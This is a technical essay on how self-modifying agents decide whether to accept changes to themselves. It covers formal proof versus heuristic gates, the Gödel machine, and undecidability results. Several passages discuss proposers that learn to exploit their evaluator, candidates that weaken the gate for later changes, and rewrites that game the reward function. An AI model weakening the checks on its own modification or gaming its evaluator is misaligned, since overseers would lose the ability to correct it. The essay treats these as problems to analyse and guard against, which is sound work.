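# Heuristic Shortcuts and Formal Verification in Self-Modifying Agents under Uncertainty

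## Self-modification and the ways an agent can judge a change to itself

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own program, including the part that decides on later changes. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot or a language model that writes and runs code. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko used rules of thumb to produce new ones, and a family of programming languages from about the same time let a running program alter the interpreter executing it. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, recounts that these systems were rich but very hard to reason about, and that researchers retreated to safer designs.

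The matter is practical again because language-model agents now propose patches to their own code, new prompts and retrained versions of themselves. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the usual arrangement, in which an automatic procedure, such as a test suite or a learned reviewer, accepts or rejects each proposal. The procedure can require formal verification, which is a machine-checkable proof that the new program meets a precise statement of what it has to do. Or it can rely on heuristics, which are rules and learned estimates that take little computation and are often right, but guarantee nothing by themselves. Either way, the agent has to decide with limited computing time and incomplete knowledge of the world.

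### A robot with a choice of planners

Consider a warehouse robot that collects goods from shelves. Each order is a list of shelves to visit, and the robot's exact planner takes about 4 seconds to find the shortest route. Overnight, the robot has trained a neural network on its past routes. The network produces a route in less than half a second, usually the shortest one or close to it. The robot has to decide whether to replace the exact planner with the network.

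The *incumbent* is the robot's present program, which uses the exact planner. The *candidate* is the same program with the network in the planner's place. The *proposer* is the part of the robot that produced the candidate, here the overnight training run, and the *gate* is the procedure that accepts or rejects the candidate. If the gate accepts, the *successor* is the robot that drives out the next morning. Amin divides such systems in much the same way and notes that the proposer can be anything, including a human, a language model, or a search procedure.

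The gate also needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do and what it may assume about its surroundings. Suppose that "better" means a lower average time per order, counting both planning and driving, and that no route may run through a shelf. If the designers omit the shelf rule from the specification, even a flawless gate could install a planner that saves time by routing through shelves.

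### Accepting a bad change, missing a good one

A gate can accept a candidate that is no improvement, and it can reject one that is. Moser and colleagues define the two standard virtues of a gate by the absence of these errors. Write J(p) for the true score of a program p. J may be something that nobody can compute, such as the robot's average time over every order it will ever receive. With p as the incumbent and q as the candidate:

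- The gate is *sound* if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p).
- The gate is *complete* if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A gate that accepts every change is complete, and one that rejects every change is sound because it never lets in a bad planner, though the robot then never replaces its 4-second planner. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) therefore defines success as keeping the total risk from wrong acceptances bounded while continuing to accept good changes. Without the second condition, a gate that rejects everything would count as a solution.

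Real gates accept faulty changes and reject good ones, in very unequal numbers. *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions with the help of small functions that it writes and adds to its own special-purpose language. To test the gate for these functions, the experimenters made 138 faulty copies of 14 correct ones, each with a single planted bug. A gate that checked only whether the code ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, accepted 129 of the 138. The full gate, which also uses an independent reference, accepted none of them, though it accepted 10 when the reference had the same bug as the candidate. A language model acting as judge rejected 2 of the 14 correct functions. Fourteen functions is a small sample, and single planted bugs may well be easier to catch than a proposer's own mistakes.

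Wrongly accepting the network is also worse than wrongly rejecting it. After a wrong rejection, the robot loses a few seconds per order and the proposer can resubmit the network the next week with better evidence, whereas a wrong acceptance puts a bad planner in control of the robot. This is the usual reason for putting soundness first and then asking how much completeness the agent can give up for it.

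### What a formal proof is

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an exact language. Every statement on the list is either an axiom or assumption, which the proof takes as given, or the result of applying a fixed rule of inference to earlier lines. In a much shortened form, a proof about the robot's network might run like this:

1. For any list of shelves, the network performs at most 40 million operations. (Assumption, from a count in the code.)
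2. The robot's chip completes each operation in at most 10 nanoseconds. (Assumption, about the hardware.)
3. A program that performs at most *n* operations, each taking at most *t*, finishes within *n* × *t*. (Axiom.)
4. The network delivers a route within 0.4 seconds. (From lines 1, 2 and 3.)

A real proof would break each of these steps into many smaller ones, small enough for a program to check mechanically. The program confirms that each line either is a permitted assumption or matches the pattern of a rule, which requires no knowledge of warehouses or networks. The proof guarantees its conclusion only if the assumptions are true. If the chip slows down when it is hot, line 2 is false, and line 4 may be false too, even though every step is valid.

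Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one by search. The work of checking grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length, but the number of sequences to search grows exponentially, because a searcher who starts from the axioms has to choose what to write at every line. If ten moves are possible at each line, a thirty-line proof is one of 10³⁰ possible sequences.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) measured a similar gap using small programs instead of proofs. The task was to repair a program with eight yes-or-no inputs by choosing AND, OR or XOR at each of seven points, which leaves 2,187 possible programs. A checker compared each proposed program with the required output on every possible input. Blind search, which tried the programs in a fixed order, needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average. In a second search, the checker also returned an input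 on which each rejected program failed, and the search skipped any later program that failed on an input already collected. This reduced the average to 10.42 calls. Lu warns against reading this as a hundredfold reduction in computing time, since the skipping takes work too. Both searches used the same checker, which would accept the same set of programs, so the second search found a correct program sooner without affecting whether the accepted program was correct.

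A gate built on proof can therefore work with an untrusted proposer. Amin traces the pattern to LCF, a proof system that Robin Milner described in 1972, in which an untrusted front end produces the evidence and a small trusted checker validates it. The evidence submitted with a candidate is its *certificate*. The checker and everything else that has to be assumed correct form the *trusted core*, and a smaller core leaves fewer places where a fatal mistake could go unnoticed.

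In one of Amin's examples, such a gate controls the changes that an interpreter, a program that executes other programs, makes to itself. The gate admits a change only with a proof that everything that already worked will keep giving the same result. One proposal lets a number act as multiplication, so that the expression (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. It has the required proof, so the gate admits it, and (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3 afterwards. No such proof can exist for a proposal to double every numeric result, so the gate rejects it.

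A proof gate is sound as long as its assumptions are true and its checker works. It tends to be far from complete, because it rejects every change that comes without a proof, even if the change is good. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known design of this kind, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It rewrites its own code only after it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful.

### What a heuristic is

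The robot could instead replay last week's 1,000 orders through the network and accept the swap if the total time is lower than the incumbent's logged total. At 0.4 seconds per order, the planning takes about seven minutes, and the method requires no proof. The replay is a heuristic that is a good guide to the extent that next week's orders resemble last week's, which the test can't guarantee.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the everyday example of picking basketball players by height. Height and skill are correlated, so the rule works better than picking at random. But the tallest applicants, as a group, will predictably stand out less for their skill than for their height. The same thing happens when a gate picks the best-scoring of many candidates, because the winner's score reflects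 luck as well as merit.

The robot uses heuristics in two places. The network is a learned heuristic for finding good routes, but the gate can still include proofs about it, such as a proof that it meets the time limit above. The replay test is a heuristic within the gate, and it could also be used to test an exact planner. An agent can therefore use heuristics in its daily work without relying on them to decide which ones to adopt.

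### Not knowing the world, and not knowing what follows

The robot does not know whether a pallet will block aisle 7 tomorrow afternoon. This is *empirical uncertainty*, ignorance of a fact about the world, and the robot can address it by looking or by estimating from experience.

The robot also does not know whether there is some list of shelves for which the network returns a route twice as long as necessary. Further observation would not help. The robot already has the network's complete code and the map of the warehouse, which together determine the answer, but there are far too many lists to try in the computing time it has. This second sort of ignorance, not knowing what follows from what one already knows, is called *logical uncertainty*. A technical report by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, summarised in *New report* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),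 a research non-profit, describes a reasoner that knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. Demski and Garrabrant describe the extreme case of an agent that is certain of the exact mathematical description of its universe but uncertain of most of what that description implies.

A proof removes only logical uncertainty, but it can still be useful in a warehouse full of people and pallets because the proven statement can be about probabilities. Suppose the network's routes cross the same aisles as the exact planner's and at most one more, and take at most 1 second longer to drive when nothing is in the way. Suppose also that any aisle is blocked with probability at most 0.05, and that a blockage delays the drive by at most 40 seconds. Then the extra aisle adds at most 0.05 × 40 = 2 seconds on average and the longer drive adds at most 1 second, while planning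 takes 3.6 seconds less. The successor is therefore faster by at least 0.6 seconds per order on average. Given the assumptions, this is a theorem, and it holds regardless of which aisles are blocked on a given day.

No proof can supply the 0.05, which comes from observing the aisles and may stop being accurate when a new supplier starts stacking pallets in the wrong place. Uncertainty about the world therefore moves into the proof's assumptions, where it is at least explicit. Moser and colleagues allow for this by defining the score J so that it can be an expected reward in a random environment. They add that a program can compute such a score exactly if the time horizon is fixed, the possible actions and observations are finite in number, the probabilities and rewards are known fractions, and the agent's computation per step is capped. In a warehouse, the probabilities and rewards are seldom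 known exactly. However, much of what the robot needs to know about a new planner concerns code rather than pallets. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* makes the related point that self-modification takes place, at least at first, inside a computer chip, which is about as deterministic an environment as anyone can build.

### A change to the judge

If the robot drives down a blocked aisle, it loses a minute, and the same program then decides where to go next. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on how he expected powerful AI systems to behave, Omohundro (2009) argued that replacing the program, by contrast, affects the system's entire future. A more efficient algorithm helps on every later occasion, but a change that subtly alters the system's goals does lasting damage, and future versions will make further modifications of their own.

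The decision is delicate because the successor will judge those further modifications. A candidate might explicitly change how they are judged, for example by editing the gate to replay 100 orders instead of 1,000, which weakens the test for every later candidate. The test can also change while the gate's code stays the same. The robot's gate compares each candidate with the incumbent, so once the network replaces the exact planner, the next candidate only has to beat the network, including any flaws it has.

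For the explicit case, Amin proposes a tower of gates, in which a gate's criteria can be changed only through the gate one level up. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski states the general requirement that a system must both start out with a desirable property and have no motive to remove its own safeguards later. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argues that something like proof is desirable here even without any hope of absolute safety, because an agent that rewrites itself many times should not run an independent risk of catastrophe at each rewrite.

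The robot's decision about one planner raises three questions. Does searching for a proof use more resources than the better planner would ever save? What can heuristics do in place of proof, both for a single change and over a long series of changes? Can an agent combine the two, using learned heuristics for the search and a proof for the final judgment?

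## Requiring a proof: the Gödel machine

The warehouse robot cannot fully test a new program and then go back to the old one. A program's value is the total reward it earns until the robot goes out of service, so a full test would last that long. Some effects of a change, such as those of a weakened gate, may take years to appear. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed replacing the test with a proof of how it would turn out, since a short proof can cover decades of behaviour. He named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The machine's proofs are likewise about the machine itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

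### What the machine starts with

The machine runs in steps, from t = 1 to its final step, t = T. Its *state*, s, is a single string of bits that holds everything inside the machine: its program p, its working memory, its latest input and a clock. Everything outside, such as the shelves and the pallets, is the environment, Env. Since p is part of s, an instruction that can write to s can also rewrite the program.

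The goal is to maximize a utility function u. The standard example is the expected sum of all rewards from the present step to the last:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E_μ is the average over the ways the world might respond, weighted by a probability distribution μ. The machine need not be given μ itself, only a set M of possible distributions that includes μ. The designers can choose a different utility, such as worst-case reward, as long as they can define it formally.

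At step 1, p has two parts that share the processor. The *initial policy*, e(1), deals with the world. It can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and Schmidhuber expects it to be suboptimal. For the robot, it would be the exact planner and the code that drives the wheels. The other part is the *proof searcher*, which reasons from axioms that the designers have stored in p:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes s from one step to the next. One of them might state that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless a certain bit signals a jump.
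- Reward axioms give the cost of each computation and each action, and define which inputs count as reward or punishment.
- Environment axioms describe what the designers know about the world. They can be as strong as a complete prediction or as weak as "the world follows some computable probability distribution".
- Standard axioms of arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings allow the searcher to calculate with all of this.
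- Initial-state axioms give the contents of s at step 1, including p.
- Utility axioms define u.

The program p therefore contains a description of itself. This doesn't require infinite space, because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

One instruction lets the machine record part of its state s, such as the latest camera input, as a theorem with a time attached. The machine can also run a piece of code and use this instruction to record the output, which is sometimes the fastest way to find out what the code does.

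### The target theorem

Three variables inside s control a rewrite. The variable *proof* holds the lines derived so far, *switchprog* holds a program that would carry out a proposed rewrite, and *switchbit* is a bit that starts at 0. The machine cannot run *switchprog* while *switchbit* is 0.

The searcher tries out *proof techniques*, which are programs that write a *switchprog* and build up a proof about it. A proof technique can lengthen the proof only by adding an axiom, applying an inference rule to earlier lines, or recording an observation. A bad technique can waste time, but it cannot insert a false step, so the proposer needs no more trust here than in the LCF system. An instruction named *check* acts as the gate. It looks at whether the last line of the proof has this form, which Schmidhuber calls the *target theorem*:

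u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

- t₁ is a step in the near future. Checking and switching take time, so the theorem has to concern a moment that the machine has not yet reached.
- s(t₁) and Env(t₁) are the states of the machine and of the environment at that moment.
- The sign ⊕ means "with this one bit set to the given value and everything else unchanged".
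- The left side is the expected utility if the machine runs *switchprog* at t₁.
- The right side is the expected utility if p carries on as before, which includes searching for other rewrites.

If the machine reaches such a line before t₁, *check* sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and transfers control to *switchprog*. That program may then overwrite any of the software, including the policy, the axioms, the searcher, and *check* itself.

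Suppose that the robot has 100,000 orders left and that its utility is the number of seconds it saves compared with the exact planner. A rewrite would delete the proof searcher to free memory and install the neural network, which saves 0.6 seconds per order, or 60,000 seconds in total. Suppose also that the searcher, if left running, would need another 1,000 orders to find a planner that saves one second per order. Continuing the search would save 99,000 seconds, so the target theorem for this rewrite is false.

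If the rewrite instead installs the network but leaves the searcher running at the same speed, the robot saves 600 seconds over the first 1,000 orders and 99,000 seconds afterwards, and the target theorem is true. Both rewrites install the same network, but they differ in how they affect the changes that could have come later.

The proof only has to establish which of these totals is larger, not their exact values. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. Making the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so it may be easy to prove that it yields more utility than leaving the code unchanged, even if nobody can calculate the utility of either option.

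### The optimality theorem, and what it is relative to

By the *global optimality theorem*, if the machine runs a *switchprog* after proving the target theorem, then running it has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. So although the machine accepts the first improvement it can prove, it won't install a mediocre planner when waiting another hour for an excellent one has a higher expected utility.

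The right side of the target theorem is the utility of leaving p as it is. Leaving p as it is keeps the searcher running, and the searcher would go on to install any other rewrites it could prove useful. The right side therefore already includes the value of those rewrites, minus the utility lost to the delay and the work of finding them. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

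That last step needs a stronger assumption than the one in the theorem. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Consistent axioms can still be false, for example by giving the wrong speed for the robot's chip, so the step also needs everything they imply about utility to be true. Schmidhuber does note elsewhere in the paper that physical hardware makes errors, and that a realistic machine may have to work with statements that hold only with a certain probability.

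A switch is "globally optimal" only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher, because the proof compares switching now with continuing to run this particular program. Suppose a planner would save the robot two seconds per order, but the searcher would need 150,000 orders to find it. The robot has only 100,000 orders left, so this planner adds nothing to the expected utility of continuing, and the machine can make a "globally optimal" switch to something much worse than that planner. A slow searcher makes the condition for switching easier to meet, because waiting for it to find something better is worth little.

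The theorem does address the risk that a change might weaken the judge of later changes. Utility is counted to the end of the machine's life, so a proof that a rewrite raises utility must account for every later change that the rewrite makes possible or prevents. If a rewrite made the gate accept harmful candidates, the expected harm would count on the left side. Likewise, the machine cannot replace its utility function u with one that gives huge rewards for nothing, because it would first have to prove that the replacement is good according to the present u. How a machine could prove such things about a successor that still relies on proofs is a harder question, which involves Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

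A relaxed version of the target theorem replaces > with ≥, so the machine rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change will do no harm. This gate is no longer sound under the earlier definition, because it can accept a candidate that is only as good as the incumbent.

### Heuristics inside the design

The proof requirement applies only to the decision whether to run *switchprog*, and the rest of the initial program can be heuristic. For example, the policy e(1) can be a neural network that nobody has proved anything about. Choosing which proof techniques to try first is also heuristic, and most of the practical difficulty is in making that choice.

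Schmidhuber searches through proof techniques, which are programs that generate proofs, rather than listing all possible proofs in order of length, because a short program can generate a long proof. A proof that repeats the same ten lines for each of a million memory cells has ten million lines, but a program of a few instructions can generate it with a loop. His method, *bias-optimal proof search*, adapts an algorithm by Leonid Levin. It starts with a probability P(w) for every proof technique w, which expresses how promising w looks in advance. For example, if there are K possible instructions, a technique of l instructions could have probability K⁻ˡ, so that shorter techniques have higher probability and get more time.

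The search then runs in phases. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ, stops it after 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, and undoes its changes to the working memory. A technique's time limit doubles with each phase. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, not counting the undoing. If technique w needs f(k) steps to prove a theorem of difficulty k, it will succeed in the first phase in which 2ⁱ × P(w) is at least f(k). All the phases up to and including that one take fewer than 4 × f(k) / P(w) steps in total.

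Schmidhuber states the result as O(f(k)), which means that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best technique would take alone, and that this constant does not depend on k. The constant contains 1/P(w), so it can be enormous. Suppose the language has 10 instructions and the right technique is 20 instructions long and runs for 1,000 steps. Then P(w) is 10⁻²⁰, and the bound is 4 × 10²³ steps, or about 13 million years at a billion steps per second. If the designers add 10 instructions that each supply a useful lemma, and this shortens the technique to 8 instructions, the bound falls to about 28 hours. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems the designers should supply at the start so that the searcher does not have to prove them from scratch.

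Schmidhuber's answer to the constant overhead is that the machine can improve its own searcher, and that its utility function takes constants into account. The searcher can also keep the first technique that succeeds and spend half its time on techniques that begin with it. However, the slow initial searcher has to find the first useful rewrite before any of this helps.

Searching for proofs takes time away from acting, and u accounts for the reward lost, so the machine can prove that it should search less. Schmidhuber lists rewrites that change how time is divided between policy and searcher, and one that deletes the searcher in a world where the best policy is to repeat a single action forever. In another example, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that it has to leave now. It can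 then use the relaxed theorem to change just that part of its policy and decide the rest later.

The Gödel machine can stop requiring proofs if it first proves that the change is worthwhile. Its initial program runs a *switchprog* only after proving a target theorem, but that *switchprog* can replace this rule with another. If the robot could prove that replaying 1,000 orders is a good enough test for planners, given the time it saves and the mistakes it misses, it could use the replay instead of a proof to decide which planners to accept. Schmidhuber does not expect the machine to abandon proof search in most cases.

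### Two provers that cannot rewrite themselves

The closest predecessors of the Gödel machine are two systems by Marcus Hutter, which also search for proofs but cannot change their own search procedure. HSEARCH solves problems with a definite answer, such as factoring a number into primes. It lists proofs in order of size, looking for programs that provably give the right answer for every input within a stated time. It spends most of its time running whichever of these programs has the best proven time limit for the current input. Its running time is at most 1 + ε times that of the fastest program that provably solves the problem, plus a constant that does not depend on the input, where ε can be as small as the designer likes. The constant, which covers the search for proofs, may be enormous.

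AIXI(t,l) applies a similar idea to an agent that acts for reward. It is a computable relative of AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which needs unlimited computing power. Before it acts, AIXI(t,l) goes through every proof up to L bits long. It keeps the programs that have at most l bits, run for at most t steps per cycle, and provably never predict more than their expected reward. In each cycle, it then runs all the programs it has kept, which may be as many as 2ˡ, and takes the action of the one with the highest prediction.

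The setup takes time of order L × 2ᴸ, and each cycle takes time of order t × 2ˡ. With proofs of up to 1,000 bits, the setup would need about 10³⁰⁴ operations. With programs of up to 100 bits, each action could require running about 10³⁰ programs. Both figures are constants, so both systems count as asymptotically optimal.

Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine could start with AIXI(t,l) as its initial policy and then escape this overhead. His example is a world in which the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. A short proof might show that the machine would earn more reward by abandoning the setup, which earns none, and pressing the lever. The machine also has to prove less than HSEARCH, which looks for a program that is correct for all inputs even if only one matters. The Gödel machine needs to prove only the target theorem. These advantages depend on a short proof existing and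 on the searcher finding it in time, and neither is guaranteed in a more complex world.

### Attempts to build one

In the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011), Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had fully implemented a Gödel machine before. They had built a virtual machine (a simulated computer) for a programming language whose programs can inspect and alter themselves, and had found several gaps in the original specification. The specification left unclear how the state should encode the environment, the lifetime and the rewards. The target theorem mentioned *switchbit* but did not explicitly connect it to *switchprog*, and a sum over all future time steps was awkward to program.

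They solved these problems together by replacing future time steps with a *continuation*, an explicit representation of the instructions the machine has yet to execute. The new target theorem compares the utility of two continuations that start from the same expected future state. One waits until time t and runs *switchprog*, and the other runs the *scheduler*, which shares the processor between the policy and the searcher. The reward function always comes from the present machine, even when it evaluates a possible future version of itself, because a rewrite could otherwise score well just by changing the reward function.

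Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also described two ways to search. The machine can derive theorems from the axioms until one has the right form. Alternatively, it can start with a promising candidate, such as a program that applies modern compiler optimizations, and run both continuations on a copy of itself until it settles the inequality or runs out of time.

They claimed that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. The searcher might take 50% of the processing time until the first rewrite, and a computer twice as fast would make up for that. But the faster computer would also double the speed of the original program. On the same hardware, the robot's 4-second planner would take 8 seconds per order for as long as the searcher found nothing.

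Two years later, MIRI's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* described the implementation as ongoing work. Steunebrink's new system, Sleight, allowed a program to interrupt and inspect itself at about 50 million points per second on an ordinary desktop computer, and he considered that part of the problem solved. He was still encoding the exact behaviour of the system's instructions in a form that a program running on it could reason about. This encoding provides the hardware axioms, which the searcher needs to prove anything about a rewrite. He was "not too optimistic" that one could program a Gödel machine, sit back and wait, and he was working in parallel on a system that people would raise and correct much like a child.

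Neither the 2011 paper nor the 2013 interview reports any rewrite that a Gödel machine proved useful. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review self-improving systems in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and find that systems in practical use have replaced the proof requirement with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, judges changes by tests. They also find that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

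Zhang and colleagues claim, as a theoretical result, that a certain class of self-inspecting programs is equivalent to the Gödel machine and inherits its optimality. They later concede, though, that such a program can look only a limited number of steps ahead and approaches optimality only as that limit grows without bound. The result therefore does not help with finding the first proof within a machine's lifetime.

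### Whether the machine would ever switch

If the searcher never completes a proof of a target theorem, the machine keeps its initial program permanently. Schmidhuber accepts that this can happen. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so even a machine with unlimited time must miss some real improvements. A machine with limited time and memory will miss more, because the proof has to fit within those limits. For some environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber's reply, which he repeated in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005), is that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either".

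This is fair about proving, since no human can prove what has no proof, but humans often improve programs without proving anything. An engineer who wanted to know whether the neural network was better than the exact planner would test the network on last week's orders and install it if it did well. She would sometimes be wrong, but over the years the robot would probably get faster.

Schmidhuber's earlier work is another counterexample. In the 1990s, he and his colleagues built learning programs that modified themselves and periodically undid changes that had not led to faster reward over the program's life so far. By his account, these programs solved a complex task without using proofs, in an environment with far more possible states than most in the literature. He presents the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory, because a record of past success does not show that a change was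 the best available. That may be true, but the older programs did improve themselves, and no one has reported a Gödel machine doing so.

The best defence is that the machine can use the engineer's evidence too. It can run the replay and record the result as a theorem. If an environment axiom stated that next week's orders follow the same probability distribution as last week's, the machine could then use the axioms of probability to derive the expected saving. Schmidhuber makes this point in general terms when he addresses whether formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world. On this view, the engineer's reasoning is already a rough proof, and the machine requires only the missing steps.

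The missing steps are the hard ones, though. Someone has to state as an axiom what the engineer assumes about next week's orders. The engineer also compares the network only with the exact planner, while the target theorem requires a comparison with everything the searcher might otherwise find during the rest of the robot's life. If a rewrite leaves the searcher unchanged, the machine may be able to show that the searcher will find the same things either way. For a larger rewrite, the machine has to reason about the results of searches it has not carried out.

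Schmidhuber says he does not know whether humans are probabilistic Gödel machines, but the system they start out with for reasoning about uncertainty seems to him to differ substantially from traditional logic and the calculus of expected values. Humans may therefore succeed in many cases where a Gödel machine would still be searching. His reply answers the objection only when an improvement lacks both a proof and good evidence. When the evidence is good but the derivation is long, the machine forgoes an improvement that a human engineer would make. How often that happens depends on how much computation it takes to find a proof.

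## What proof costs and what no automatic check can decide

People who call proof "too costly" for a self-modifying agent can mean several different things. There may be no procedure that judges every candidate modification correctly, even with unlimited time. A proof may exist that the agent can't find in time. The proof may depend on an expected reward that takes too long to calculate. Or engineers may have to spend years writing the proof by hand. A faster computer doesn't help with the first problem and helps only a little with some of the others.

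### A candidate that contains a copy of the gate

Suppose the robot's designers want a gate that always reaches a verdict and is both sound and complete. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can be such a gate. They use a very simple score: J(p) is 1 if program p, given the input 0, stops and outputs 1, and J(p) is 0 otherwise. The proof runs as follows:

1. Let the incumbent p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0.
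2. Let the candidate q contain a copy of the gate. When q runs, it first applies this copy to the proposal to replace p with q.
3. If the copy accepts, q outputs 0. If the copy rejects, q outputs 1.
4. If the gate accepts q, then J(q) = 0. The gate has accepted a candidate that is no improvement, so it is not sound.
5. If the gate rejects q, then J(q) = 1. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

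For step 2, q needs access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a q exists. Since the gate always finishes, q does too.

The argument also works for less artificial scores, such as a success rate or an expected reward. The score must depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and at least two programs must have different scores.

Much of this was already known. In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once the incumbent is fixed, "scores higher than the incumbent" is one of these undecidable properties. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Jiří Wiedermann with applying Rice's theorem to self-modification in 2012, and Moser and colleagues concede that their result about gates nearly restates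 the theorem. They add an explicit candidate that is "good if rejected and bad if accepted". This is an extreme version of a proposer that has learned to exploit its evaluator.

The explicit candidate also settles a question that Rice's theorem leaves open, which is whether a gate could avoid judging every candidate and just read the proposer's code and pick out one improvement whenever the list contains any. Moser and colleagues show that no program can always do this. For any such program, they construct a proposer whose list consists of one special candidate followed by endless copies of the incumbent. The special candidate runs the program on this same list, outputs 0 if the program picks it, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the program picks the special candidate, that candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the program picks anything else, or nothing, the special candidate outputs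 1 and the program has missed the only improvement on the list.

Randomness does not help. Suppose a gate flips coins, accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3. If it always halts, whatever the coins show, there are only finitely many possible sequences of flips. An ordinary program could run through them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible. The permitted error of one third is a small concession, because under a bound given by Lu, a majority vote over 101 independent runs would cut it to below 0.4% without changing which candidates the gate accepts.

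Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn about the gate by observing which candidates it accepts or rejects. The theorems do not cover a gate that relies on human judgement, because Moser and colleagues do not model the human as a program, so whether human judgement would do any better remains open.

The candidate q defeats only the gate it contains. Suppose this gate is sound and therefore rejects q. A second gate with a larger time allowance can run q until the copy inside it rejects and q outputs 1, and then correctly accept q. Some other candidate defeats the second gate. The theorem rules out a single gate that is right about every candidate, but it does not identify any improvement that every gate must miss.

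### Guarantees under a time limit

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting the time. Their procedure takes a fixed number of proposals, allows a fixed number of steps for generating each one, and runs each for at most T steps. It returns the first candidate that beats the incumbent on a *bounded score*, which counts only answers that arrive within T steps. It always finishes, and any candidate it returns beats the incumbent on the bounded score. If all the proposals arrive in time and at least one is an improvement on that score, it finds one.

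The self-referential candidate now runs out of time and scores 0, because it would have to run the whole search procedure inside itself, which takes more than T steps.

However, the bounded score can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this happens every time. Suppose the robot has to plan routes for ten orders, and the gate counts only the correct routes that arrive within the time limit. The incumbent gets all ten right, but too late. Each update makes one more order fast and gets one more order wrong:

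| Updates accepted | Correct and on time | Correct but late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all five updates. None of the programs contains a copy of the gate, and no adversary is involved. The updates count as a loss because the true score in this example gives full credit for a late route. If late routes are worthless, the bounded score is the right one and the robot has improved. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger time limit, which would reveal the lost routes.

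### Finding a proof that exists

A time limit makes the question decidable, but answering it may still take longer than the agent has. Similarly, whether a formula has a proof of a given length is decidable, but finding out may take too long. *Does resolving PvNP require a paradigm shift?* (2010) quotes a 1956 letter to John von Neumann in which Gödel described a machine that decides whether a formula F has a proof of length n. Such a machine is easy to build because it can try every string of n symbols. Gödel wanted to know how quickly such a machine's running time must grow with n.

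With the simple method, search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If there are ten possible moves at each line, a computer a thousand times faster can search proofs only three lines longer in the same time.

A much better method probably does not exist, because deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are short and quick to check. A problem in this class is NP-complete if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every other problem in the class. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

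The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a formula's yes-or-no variables makes the formula true. The formula might have, say, 300 variables. If such a setting exists, there is a short proof that it does, consisting of the setting and a calculation that it works. A program that quickly found short proofs would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

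A gate often needs the opposite kind of proof, one showing that *no* list of shelves leads the robot's network to plan a route through a shelf. One bad list refutes this, but a proof that there are none may have to be very long. *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation* (2025) gives the precise result for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". If some proof system had a proof of every true formula whose length was at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the formula, then two classes of problems, NP and coNP, would be the same, and most researchers think they are different.

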